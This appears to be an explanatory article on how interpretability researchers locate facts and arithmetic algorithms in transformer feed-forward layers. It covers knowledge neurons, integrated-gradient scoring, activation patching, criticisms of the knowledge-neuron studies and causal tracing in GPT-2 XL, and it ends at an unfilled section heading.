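# Locating facts and locating algorithms in the feed-forward layers of transformers

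## What does it mean to locate a fact or an algorithm inside a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. After "The capital of Ireland is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Dublin", and after "226 - 68 =", on "158". Both answers come from training, which adjusted the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fitted a very large body of text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which weights in a trained network do what. In this field, a localisation is a claim that certain components are responsible for a given behaviour.

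Completing the first prompt requires a fact. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Ireland, capital, Dublin. The prompt supplies the subject and relation and leaves the object blank, and researchers usually count a model as knowing the fact if it fills in the blank correctly. Nothing in the name "Ireland" or the notion of a capital implies Dublin. A system that had never encountered the pairing could only guess, so a model that reliably gets it right must store the pairing somewhere in its weights. It could store the pairing in a handful of weights or spread it over millions.

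The second prompt is different because its answer can be worked out from the question. Schoolbook subtraction starts with the units, where 6 minus 8 needs a borrow, giving 16 minus 8, or 8. The borrow reduces the tens digit from 2 to 1, so the tens need a borrow too, giving 11 minus 6, or 5. One hundred is left, so the result is 158. This is an algorithm, a procedure that computes answers for a whole class of inputs through intermediate quantities, here the borrows and the separate digits. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses this same subtraction as its running example and asks whether language models carry out a procedure like this or have memorised sums from their training text. With whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 and no negative answers, there are 501,501 possible subtractions, and a table of them should fit in a network with eight billion weights.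 But to memorise the whole table, the model would need training text that contained every entry. A model could also do something in between, such as use a stock of partial rules that each narrow the answer down.

Researchers searching for a fact want to know where one answer comes from, while those searching for an algorithm want to know how a model arrives at answers for inputs that never occurred together in training. The same kind of experimental result can therefore support one claim and undermine the other. Suppose removing a few weights stops a model from answering "Dublin" but doesn't affect "Paris" or "Madrid". That is about the strongest evidence one can get for a located fact. But if removing a few weights spoils 226 - 68 and leaves 227 - 68 intact, those weights seem to store a single answer, like one line in a table, which is evidence against an algorithm. Despite this difference,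 both kinds of search have concentrated on the network's feed-forward layers and used much the same methods.

### From tokens to logits

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, units of text that may be whole words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Numbers can also take one token or several. In Llama3-8B, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues study, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token, so "226 - 68 =" is four tokens and the answer, "158", is one. The model doesn't receive the digits 2, 2 and 6 separately, so any procedure that worked digit by digit would have to recover them first.

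Each token then becomes a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or several thousand numbers. From here on the model keeps one running vector at each token position and passes it up through a stack of layers. Every layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward, and each block computes an output and adds it to the running vector. In the notation of a recent survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified:

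x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feed-forward(x_mid)

(Both lines leave out a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in range.) The running vector is called the residual stream, a term popularised by *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It matters for localisation because each block only adds to it. The vector at the top of the stack therefore equals the original token vector plus the output of every block, and one can ask how much any single block contributed.

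Attention moves information between positions. In models that generate text from left to right, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model predicts the word after "The capital of Ireland is" at the position of "is", so attention has to bring the necessary information from "Ireland" and "capital" to that position. In the subtraction, the model makes its prediction at the equals sign, two positions after the minus sign and three after 226. The feed-forward layer instead transforms the vector at each position separately.

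At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Researchers often report effects in logits because contributions to them add up, as they do in the residual stream. Raising the logit of "Dublin" by one multiplies its odds against any other given token by about 2.7, whatever the odds were before.

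### The feed-forward layer as a memory

In a typical transformer the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights and attention the remaining third. In its classic form a feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function f between them. The first matrix expands the incoming vector x into a longer one, often four times as long, f acts on each entry, and the second matrix brings the result back to the original length. Each entry of the long inner vector is a neuron. Written neuron by neuron, and without constant terms, the layer is a sum:

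feed-forward(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Neuron i has two weight vectors, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The key determines which inputs activate the neuron. The dot product x · kᵢ is large if x points in a similar direction to kᵢ, and the function f turns this dot product into the activation. A common choice for f is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron adds nothing when the dot product is negative. Otherwise, the neuron multiplies vᵢ by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

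The names come from the neural key-value memory, an older device that compares an input with a list of keys and returns a blend of the matching values. (Attention has its own "keys" and "values", which are different things.) In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020, usually cited as 2021) pointed out that the formula for this memory is almost identical to the formula for a feed-forward layer. The difference is that the memory uses a softmax, which forces the weights of the blend to sum to one, whereas in a feed-forward layer hundreds of neurons may fire strongly at once, or very few. The resemblance alone proves little, and the paper became influential because it tried to find out what the memories contain. It is the starting point for the search for both facts and algorithms in these layers.

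Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million weights, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each feed-forward layer had 4,096 neurons (65,536 in all), and they picked ten at random from every layer. They computed the activation of each of these 160 neurons on every opening fragment of every sentence in the training text (the first token, the first two tokens, and so on). They then gave a graduate student in language processing the 25 fragments that activated each neuron most. The student described the patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 and marked each as shallow (the fragments share a word or phrase) or semantic (they share a topic).

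The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the fragments fitted some pattern. One neuron in layer 1 responded to fragments that ended in "substitutes". One in layer 13 responded to fragments that ended partway through a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 responded to fragments about television shows that shared no wording. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns became more common from layer 10 upwards. An automated check on 1,600 neurons was consistent with this. Deleting the last token of a fragment changed the activation more than deleting the first, and the effect of the last token was weaker in the upper layers. The human judgements deserve some caution because only one person looked at each neuron, and the 25 fragments that activated it most strongly show its behaviour only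 at the extreme of its range.

Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the unembedding, as if it were the model's final vector, and noted which token scored highest. They then compared this top token with the token that came next in the text fragment that had activated the same neuron most strongly. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 agreement rose to 3.5%. That is low, but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing with a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens. Agreement was much higher for some neurons. One in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and 92% of the 50 fragments that activated it most continued with "part", as in "owing in large part". Among the 100 value vectors with the most sharply peaked predictions, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 agreed with at least one of their top 50 fragments.

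The last set of measurements, on how memories combine, complicates any search for the neuron behind an answer. On 4,000 new fragments, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at a time. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's summed output was not the top token of any single neuron in it. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a very common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, so Geva and colleagues suggested that individual neurons may cache only the most common patterns. Predictions were refined gradually across layers. About a third of the model's final predictions already ranked first in the residual stream within the bottom few layers. When a feed-forward layer changed the top token, the new one was usually a compromise that had ranked first in neither the layer's output nor the residual stream.

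The patterns in this study are phrases, topics and likely continuations, not facts in the sense of triples. Dai and colleagues hypothesized that feed-forward memories also store facts, and that a few "knowledge neurons" express each one. Nikankin and colleagues similarly supposed that, in arithmetic, keys might match numerical patterns, such as two odd operands, while values promote plausible answers.

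Most newer models use a gated version of the layer, in which each neuron has two input vectors. The neuron's activation is the product of two matches, one for each vector, and only one of the matches passes through the non-linear function. The layer's output is still a sum over value vectors, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) starts from that sum to study arithmetic. But a gated activation can be well below zero, in which case the neuron subtracts its value vector and lowers the scores of the tokens it would otherwise promote.

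*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested this reading on five models, including Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. It compared the models' own neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's activations into cleaner features, and found that the two scored in a similar range. In one test, a simple classifier tried to identify properties of a text from the activations. Its accuracy was 0.827 with neurons in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 0.846 with the autoencoder. But it also reached 0.798 with a transformer whose weights were random and untrained, so this comparison shows less than it seems to about what neurons learn in training.

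In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) note that most neurons mix several concepts, as the 3.6 patterns per neuron already suggested. They split a neuron's weights into components that each favour a small group of related tokens. Removing one component suppressed one part of the neuron's behaviour and left the rest largely intact. This suggests that a whole neuron is often too coarse a unit. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) trained models of up to 405 million weights and examined each key vector (the "reader") together with its value vector (the "writer"). In the largest models, 83% of neurons had a value vector that pointed against the direction their key responded to. Most neurons affected the output through neurons in later layers, and only a few, mainly near the top, affected the logits directly.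 This fits the near-zero agreement Geva and colleagues had found in their lower ten layers, and implies that translating value vectors into words describes only a minority of neurons.

### Reading and intervening

The shortcut of multiplying an internal vector by the unembedding is called the logit lens. It works on value vectors and on the residual stream, where it gives the prediction the model would make if processing stopped at that layer. Applied at each layer to "The capital of Ireland is", it would show the layer at which "Dublin" becomes the top prediction. Early layers often yield odd or superficial guesses that later ones replace. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the series "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked high in several layers, but the last layer's top prediction was "co",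 presumably the start of "copilot".

In the example, the steward was present in the middle of the network, but its presence alone does not show whether the model used it. The lens also works better at some layers than others, because intermediate layers may not express information in the same directions as the final one. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens adds a small trained correction for each layer and recovers sensible predictions at earlier layers.

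To find out what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. The crudest way is ablation, which removes a component's contribution while the rest of the model runs. One could set a neuron's activation to zero while the model processes "The capital of Ireland is" and see whether the probability of "Dublin" falls. If it does, the neuron mattered, but the test doesn't show why. The neuron might have carried the link to Dublin, or the information that the sentence is in English, or that a place name should follow. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero is also an arbitrary choice, since nothing makes it a neutral value for an activation. Many researchers therefore substitute an average. Nikankin and colleagues average over arithmetic prompts, so an ablated component still supplies what those prompts share and loses only what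 distinguishes "226 - 68 =" from the others.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, the source, and saves its activations, then runs it on a second prompt, the destination, and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Louvre is in" as the source and "The Colosseum is in" as the destination. If overwriting the output of one feed-forward layer moves the logits from "Rome" towards "Paris", that output carried information about which landmark the prompt named. This comparison doesn't show where the model represents what the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that a location comes next. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the source would show where the model represents the language.

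Lincroft and colleagues combined the two techniques. They ran a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and took the residual stream at layer 20 on the token "Tower", where the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied it into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the output switched from "Rome" to "Paris". For arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues patched activations from a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" into "226 - 68 =" and measured whether the probability of 158 fell or that of 38 rose. Because the two prompts differ in both operands and the operator, a strong effect shows that a component matters to the calculation, but not which of the three it handles.

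The direction of patching determines what it tests. Copying an activation from an intact run into a run with an altered prompt tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the altered run into the intact one tests whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component that needs two inputs at once. Restoring either input alone does nothing, so the first test misses both, but corrupting either one breaks the result, so the second test finds both. If either input is enough on its own, the first test finds both and the second misses both. This redundancy occurs in real models, where some attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) compensate when another head is disabled. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the compensating heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.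 Ablation can therefore make a component look much less important than it is when the model runs normally.

Most searches patch one component at a time. If patching a component shifts the logits by 0.5, a single patch generally cannot establish whether the shift would be the same if an earlier component had also changed, because the model is never put into the state in which both differ. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) tests the missing combinations on a well-studied circuit in the small model GPT-2. A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a task, in this case completing sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Changing the earlier component as well changed the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its usual size in the median run. This result covers one connection in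 one small model, and Kadu and colleagues call it exploratory. It is less reassuring for an algorithm than for a single stored fact, because an algorithm's steps depend on one another by design. In 226 - 68, for example, the tens digit is 5 if the units borrow and would be 6 if they did not.

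## How were facts traced to individual neurons?

The search for the neurons behind single facts began with Dai and colleagues, who posted a first version of their paper in April 2021 and published a heavily revised one in 2022. They studied BERT-base, a Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, and so reads the words on both sides of the gap. When the blank follows "The capital of Ireland is", BERT assigns a probability to every token that could fill it. The model has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, 36,864 in all. For each fact, Dai and colleagues wanted to know which of these neurons raise the probability of the correct answer. They considered activations only at the position of the blank, so a neuron that did its work at the position of "Ireland" could not qualify. (Causal tracing, a method from 2022, covers every position.)

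Dai and colleagues needed several phrasings of every fact, because a neuron that helps with one prompt may be responding to its wording rather than to the fact. They took the phrasings from ParaRel, a collection of expert-written prompt templates for 38 relations, with an average of 8.63 templates per relation. For example, the templates for a product's manufacturer include "X is produced by Y", "X is a product of Y" and "Y and its product X". They kept the 34 relations that had at least four templates.

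### Scoring a neuron

Their score uses integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to divide a network's output among its inputs. Let P(w) be the probability of the correct answer when one neuron's activation is fixed at w, and let a be the activation the neuron actually has. The gradient P′(w) is the rate at which the probability changes as w changes. One could score the neuron by multiplying the gradient at a by a itself, but this would assume that the rate is the same all the way down to zero. Integrated gradients averages the rate over the whole path from zero to a:

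score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 equal steps. Substituting u = αa turns the expression into the integral of P′(u) from 0 to a, which equals P(a) − P(0) by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Since P(0) is the probability with the neuron set to zero, the score as printed equals the probability lost by ablating that neuron.

For example, suppose P(w) = sigmoid(w − 1), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from zero to one, and the neuron's activation is 3. The probability is then 0.881, and it would be 0.269 with the neuron at zero, so the score is 0.612. The 20-step approximation gives 0.605. Gradient times activation gives only 0.315, because it uses only the gradient at w = 3, where the curve is flatter than at activations between 0 and 3.

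Few real neurons have this much influence on their own. In *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga changed activations one neuron at a time and found that output probabilities responded roughly linearly. The two scores agree when the response is linear, so integrating matters less for single neurons than the example suggests.

In practice, Dai and colleagues probably didn't vary one neuron at a time. Scoring 36,864 neurons separately, with 20 steps for each of nine prompts, would have taken about 6.6 million gradient calculations per fact. To finish in the 13.3 seconds they report on average, they would have had to do half a million calculations a second, far too many for a model of this size on their hardware. If they instead scaled up all 3,072 neurons of a layer together, each calculation would yield gradients for the whole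 layer, and the total would fall to 2,160, which fits the reported time. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) describes a similar approach, in which the activations of an entire layer change together.

Scaling a layer's neurons jointly would change the meaning of the score. Integrated gradients scores add up to the whole effect, a property that *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) calls completeness. With joint scaling, the scores of a layer's neurons add up to the probability lost by silencing all of them at once, and a single neuron's score no longer has to equal the effect of ablating it. Suppose the example had two such neurons, each with an activation of 3, and P = sigmoid(w₁ + w₂ − 1). Zeroing either one lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.881, a loss of about 0.11, because the other largely compensates. Zeroing both lowers it to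 0.269. Joint scaling splits this loss of 0.724 equally, so each neuron scores 0.362, more than three times its individual effect. Joint scaling can therefore pick out redundant neurons that single ablations would miss, but removing a high-scoring neuron alone may have little effect.

### From scores to knowledge neurons

For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They expected some of these neurons to reflect syntax or particular words. Such neurons should differ between phrasings of the fact, while neurons that express the fact should recur. The researchers therefore kept only the neurons that passed the threshold for a large enough share of the fact's prompts.

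The first version used fixed cut-offs of 0.3 times the maximum and half of the prompts, which left an average of 5.99 neurons per fact. For the published version, the researchers adjusted the required share of prompts for each relation until the average number of neurons was between two and five. The published average of 4.13 is therefore largely a result of the procedure and is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons. The effects of these neurons and the overlap between facts are more informative.

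Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. So roughly 30% of a fact's neurons were shared with another fact of the same kind, and those neurons can't be specific to one fact. They may express the relation, or just the type of answer. In the first version's examples, neuron 1122 in layer 10 is a knowledge neuron both for Baku as the capital of Azerbaijan and for Vienna as the birthplace of the composer Kurt Schwertsik. The relations differ but both answers are cities, so this neuron may just promote city names.

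Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These changes are relative, so a 29.03% cut would lower a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues put the neurons with the highest activations through the same selection procedure. Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

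They also tested whether the neurons respond to the fact in ordinary text. For each of 27,738 facts, they collected up to ten web passages that mentioned both subject and object, and blanked out the object. The average activation of the knowledge neurons was 0.485 on these passages, against 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject. For Ireland's capital, the activation was 5.77 on a sentence that called Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on one that called it an iconic destination in Ireland. One weakness of the comparison is that the blank replaced a random word in the passages with only the subject. A neuron that promotes city names would also be more active where a city was missing, even if it had nothing to do with Ireland.

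### Rewriting and erasing facts

If a value vector holds part of an answer, it should be possible to replace that answer by editing the vector. Dai and colleagues first discarded any knowledge neuron shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. They then edited each remaining neuron's value vector by subtracting a multiple of the old answer's word embedding (the vector that represents the word at the model's input) and adding a multiple of the new answer's. In the released code, *knowledge-neurons* by Hunter-DDM, the multiplier is 1 for the old answer and 8 for the new one.

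Dai and colleagues tried this on ten facts per relation, altering about four neurons each time. BERT's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases, and in 34.4% it became the intended one. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of top answers and never produced the intended one. To measure side effects, they used perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. On other facts with the same relation, perplexity rose by 8.4 after the edits to knowledge neurons and by 10.1 after the random edits. They concluded that the edits had little negative influence on other knowledge, but on facts with different relations, perplexity rose more after the edits to knowledge neurons (7.2) than after the random edits (4.3).

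In another experiment they tried to erase whole relations, choosing four that can involve private information. For each relation they took the 20 neurons that occurred most often among its facts and set their value vectors to zero.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450.0 | 2,996.0 (+106.6%) | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 (+36.7%) | +4.2% |
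| Occupation | 2,279.0 | 5,202.0 (+128.2%) | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 (+141.2%) | +10.1% |

The damage was concentrated on the intended relation in every case. But the starting perplexities for birthplace and occupation are so high that BERT can hardly have known these facts. In the first version, its accuracy before erasure was 2.62% on birthplaces and 1.09% on occupations, which left little to erase. Citizenship and work location are better tests. Citizenship was the hardest to erase, and erasing work location had the largest side effects.

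### Christiano's objections

The first version of the paper reported more striking figures. Suppressing the neurons cut the probability of the correct answer by 37.03% and doubling their activations raised it by 46.42%, while the probability of the answer to an unrelated question changed by less than half a percent in both cases. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano criticised this version in an online discussion in 2021. He accepted that the neurons mattered for the facts in question, but not that the model stored the facts in them.

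One reason to doubt that knowledge neurons store facts was that the model still gave the correct answer most of its original probability without them, so it evidently retained much of the information about each fact. Even a complete loss would not have shown that the neurons stored the fact, because breaking one part of a network may stop it from using information held elsewhere.

Christiano also saw no evidence that the neurons served only their own facts. Suppressing about six of them, 0.02% of the total, lowered the probability of unrelated correct answers by 0.39%. If suppressing each group of six neurons had the same effect, losing a tenth of all neurons would cut the probability about elevenfold (Christiano roughly estimated fiftyfold). A model trained with dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, should cope much better than that with random losses. The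 knowledge neurons therefore seemed to matter more than average for other inputs too.

The most direct objection to the method concerns how Dai and colleagues chose the neurons. Christiano suspected that any reasonable score would have found similar ones, and that searching directly for neurons whose removal does damage would probably have worked better. Attribution might just be a noisy form of that search. The formula as printed does measure the effect of removing a neuron, apart from the error of the 20-step approximation. With joint scaling, the score matches that effect less closely, but the method still selects neurons for their effect on the answer and then reports that they affect it.

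Christiano argued that doubling the activations adds little evidence, because it should raise the probability whenever the gradient is large, whatever the neuron is for. The published figures support this. The probability fell by 29.03% in the first experiment and rose by 31.17% in the second, nearly equal and opposite changes, as one would expect if the probability responded linearly and the second experiment repeated the first with the sign reversed.

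The first version's evidence on editing was three examples, all corrections of mistakes. In one, BERT had completed "Steve Jobs works for" with "Microsoft", and the edit changed this to "Apple". The right answer may already have been a close second. Christiano also pointed out that adding the new answer's embedding to the value vector of almost any active neuron should push the output towards that answer. To erase facts, Dai and colleagues had overwritten value vectors with the embedding of the unknown-word token, which might have caused other damage.

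The published version answers the objections about editing better than it answers the others. It reports success rates, includes random neurons as a control and uses zeros for erasure. Editing random neurons never produced the intended answer, so the choice of neuron matters, although Dai and colleagues did not check whether the random ones were active on the prompt. The other objections remain. Suppressing the knowledge neurons leaves about 70% of the correct answer's probability intact. The small overlap between relations shows that a knowledge neuron rarely ranks among the top few for an unrelated fact, but it could still contribute to many such facts. The baseline is weak because a neuron's activation reflects how strongly it fires, not whether it favours the right answer. The paper also does not compare its method with a direct search for damaging ablations. Dai and colleagues call their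 editing and erasure studies preliminary, a "proof of concept".

An independent open-source reimplementation, *knowledge neurons*, replicated the basic effects, with suppression and doubling producing similar changes in the uncased version of BERT-base. The effects on supposedly unrelated facts were slightly larger than in the original, possibly because some of the comparison prompts expressed the same fact. The code also extends the method to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion weights, where it scores neurons at the last position of the prompt.

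### Does the choice of score matter?

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compared eight ways of choosing neurons in GPT2-large and Llama-7B. All eight need only one ordinary run of the model and no gradients, which makes them practical for models with hundreds of thousands of neurons. The one they propose compares two readings of the residual stream:

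score = log p(answer | x + m·v) − log p(answer | x)

Here m is the neuron's activation, v is its value vector, and x is the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output. Both probabilities come from the logit lens. The score therefore measures a neuron's direct contribution to the answer, whereas a gradient also includes effects that pass through later layers.

Yu and Ananiadou compared several ways of scoring feed-forward neurons by setting the ten highest-scoring ones to zero for each of several thousand questions. In Llama-7B, zeroing the neurons chosen by their own score lowered the average probability of the correct answer the most, from 21.5% to 9.2%. Scoring neurons by the increase in probability instead of log probability lowered it to 10.0%, and scoring each neuron's contribution without the residual stream lowered it to 10.8%. Zeroing the most strongly activated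 neurons raised it slightly, to 22.9%. The pattern was the same in GPT2-large.

Christiano's guess was about half right. Several sensible scores did almost equally well, but a score has to take the answer into account to do well, and the baseline that Dai and colleagues beat does not. Yu and Ananiadou left out gradient-based methods, so their comparison doesn't show whether integrated gradients would have done better.

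The choice of score also affected where the facts appeared to be. In Llama-7B, scoring neurons by the increase in probability picked out those in layers 23 to 31, while scoring them by the increase in log probability picked out neurons from layer 17 upwards. Yu and Ananiadou attributed the difference to how the two measures change as the residual stream moves from its starting value to its final one. The log probability of the answer climbs steadily over the first two thirds of that path, but the probability rises mostly in the last third. A middle-layer neuron that multiplies a tiny probability by ten therefore gets a high score by log probability and almost none by probability.

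Yu and Ananiadou use the term "value neurons" for neurons whose output directly favours the answer. They also looked for "query neurons", which help to activate the value neurons but need not favour the answer themselves. To find them, they took the dot product of each candidate's value vector with the key of a value neuron. They also split each attention head into units with their own key and value vectors, and count these units as neurons. In both models, removing 200 attention neurons and 100 feed-forward neurons, chosen separately for each question, cut the probability of the correct answer by more than 99%. Removing 1,000 query neurons from the lower feed-forward layers cut it by 95%. Removing the same numbers of random neurons changed it by about 1% or less.

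These are still small fractions of the model, but hundreds of neurons is far more than four. Many of them also promote a whole category of tokens. One value neuron in GPT2-large has Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and Belarus among its top tokens, so it seems to promote countries in general, and something else in the model must select Ireland over Finland. Zhao and colleagues also found that a broad range of neurons could influence factual answers.

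*AcE* (2025) applies the distinction between query and value neurons to questions that chain two facts together. To name the currency of the country whose capital is Dublin, a model has to identify Ireland, which the question doesn't mention. According to *AcE*, this unstated subject triggers a cascade of activations across layers, and edits that ignore it tend to fail on such questions. *Truth Neurons* (2025) uses integrated gradients for a more general purpose, to look for neurons involved in telling true statements from false ones.

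### Do paraphrases share neurons?

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that different phrasings of a fact had in common. If knowledge neurons are tied to the fact rather than its phrasing, the discarded neurons should be mostly noise. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Knowledge Localization* on 27,610 facts from ParaRel, using GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. They gave each fact a consistency score, which is the number of neurons selected for more than one phrasing divided by the number selected for at least one. If three phrasings gave the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}, only B would recur among the four neurons, and the score would be 0.25.

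They counted a fact as inconsistent if its score was below 0.1. With the method of Dai and colleagues, 44% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 60% in LLaMA2-7b and 84% in LLaMA3-8b. Two other selection methods gave similar proportions, and all three agreed on 77% of the facts in LLaMA3-8b. But all three are variants of integrated gradients, so they could make the same errors. Noisy scores near the cut-off would also make the sets differ.

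Editing offers a check that doesn't require comparing lists. Chen and colleagues erased facts by zeroing the weights of neurons found with one phrasing, then tested the erasure on the other phrasings. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on the original phrasing and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, it scored 0.28 and 0.30. Zeroing all the neurons found with any phrasing raised the score on other phrasings of the inconsistent facts to 0.40. But it doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and lowered the score for leaving unrelated answers intact from 0.90 to 0.50.

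Chen and colleagues concluded that for most facts, the knowledge neurons depend on how the question is phrased rather than on the fact. They propose that attention selects the neurons for each phrasing. When they weakened the strongest attention connections for one phrasing, its knowledge neurons became less active, while those for the other phrasings hardly changed. Niu and colleagues had also argued in 2024 that the knowledge-neuron account was too simple.

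They then selected neurons whose scores were high on average across phrasings and varied little between them. Erasing an inconsistent fact in LLaMA3-8b with these neurons scored 0.30 on other phrasings, up from 0.04, and raised perplexity by only 9%. This somewhat weakens their conclusion. If a modest set of neurons works across phrasings, the phrasings have more in common than the separate lists suggested, and some of the inconsistency must come from cutting each list off at a threshold. Erasure was still unreliable, though, and the score on the original phrasing stayed at 0.34.

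## How were facts traced to layers and followed through the network?

The search for knowledge neurons covered only one position in each prompt, the blank where the answer belonged. A model that generates text from left to right could retrieve a fact much earlier. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", it could look up the landmark's location while processing the name, before reaching "in the city of". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing, a method that compares every position and layer, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights.

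### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching with three runs on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves all its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens so that the model can no longer identify the subject. In the third run, the researcher adds the same noise but restores the vector from the clean run at one position and layer, then lets the model continue. If the correct answer recovers, that vector carried the information about the subject that the model needed.

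Two differences in probability summarise the result:

total effect = P(answer, clean) − P(answer, noised)

indirect effect of a vector = P(answer, noised with that vector restored) − P(answer, noised)

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that, for the Space Needle prompt, adding noise to the tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 in the clean run to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.501, its indirect effect would be 0.5, a little over half of the total effect.

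Most facts are less clear-cut. Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and the average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% in the clean run to 8.5% with noise. Restoring a single vector helped a lot in two places. One, unsurprisingly, was the last token of the prompt, in the upper layers. The other was the last token of the subject ("le" in the example), in the middle layers. Restoring the vector there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise.

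The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that lower layers have added, so this result doesn't show which blocks supplied the information. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention blocks separately. Restoring one block at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers together. At the subject's last token, the effect of the feed-forward layers peaked at 6.6 points, for a window centred on layer 17, compared with 1.6 points for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. The method therefore traced facts to a band of layers covering about a fifth of the network's depth.

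A further experiment tested whether the feed-forward layers in this band are essential. Meng and colleagues again restored a clean vector at the subject's last token, but held the later feed-forward outputs at that position to their noised values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers mostly kept theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no such difference. So the information low in the network is of little use until the middle feed-forward layers have processed it, and that processing is complete by the upper layers.

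The pattern was similar in models from 334 million to 20 billion weights, but some individual facts don't follow it. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which suggests that the model was guessing from a French title. The method also can't show where the model processes the words that express the relation, because those words are intact in all three runs and restoring their vectors changes little.

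From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has memorised about it. In their account, these outputs add up over several layers, and attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well.

### Why one study pointed to the top layers and the other to the middle

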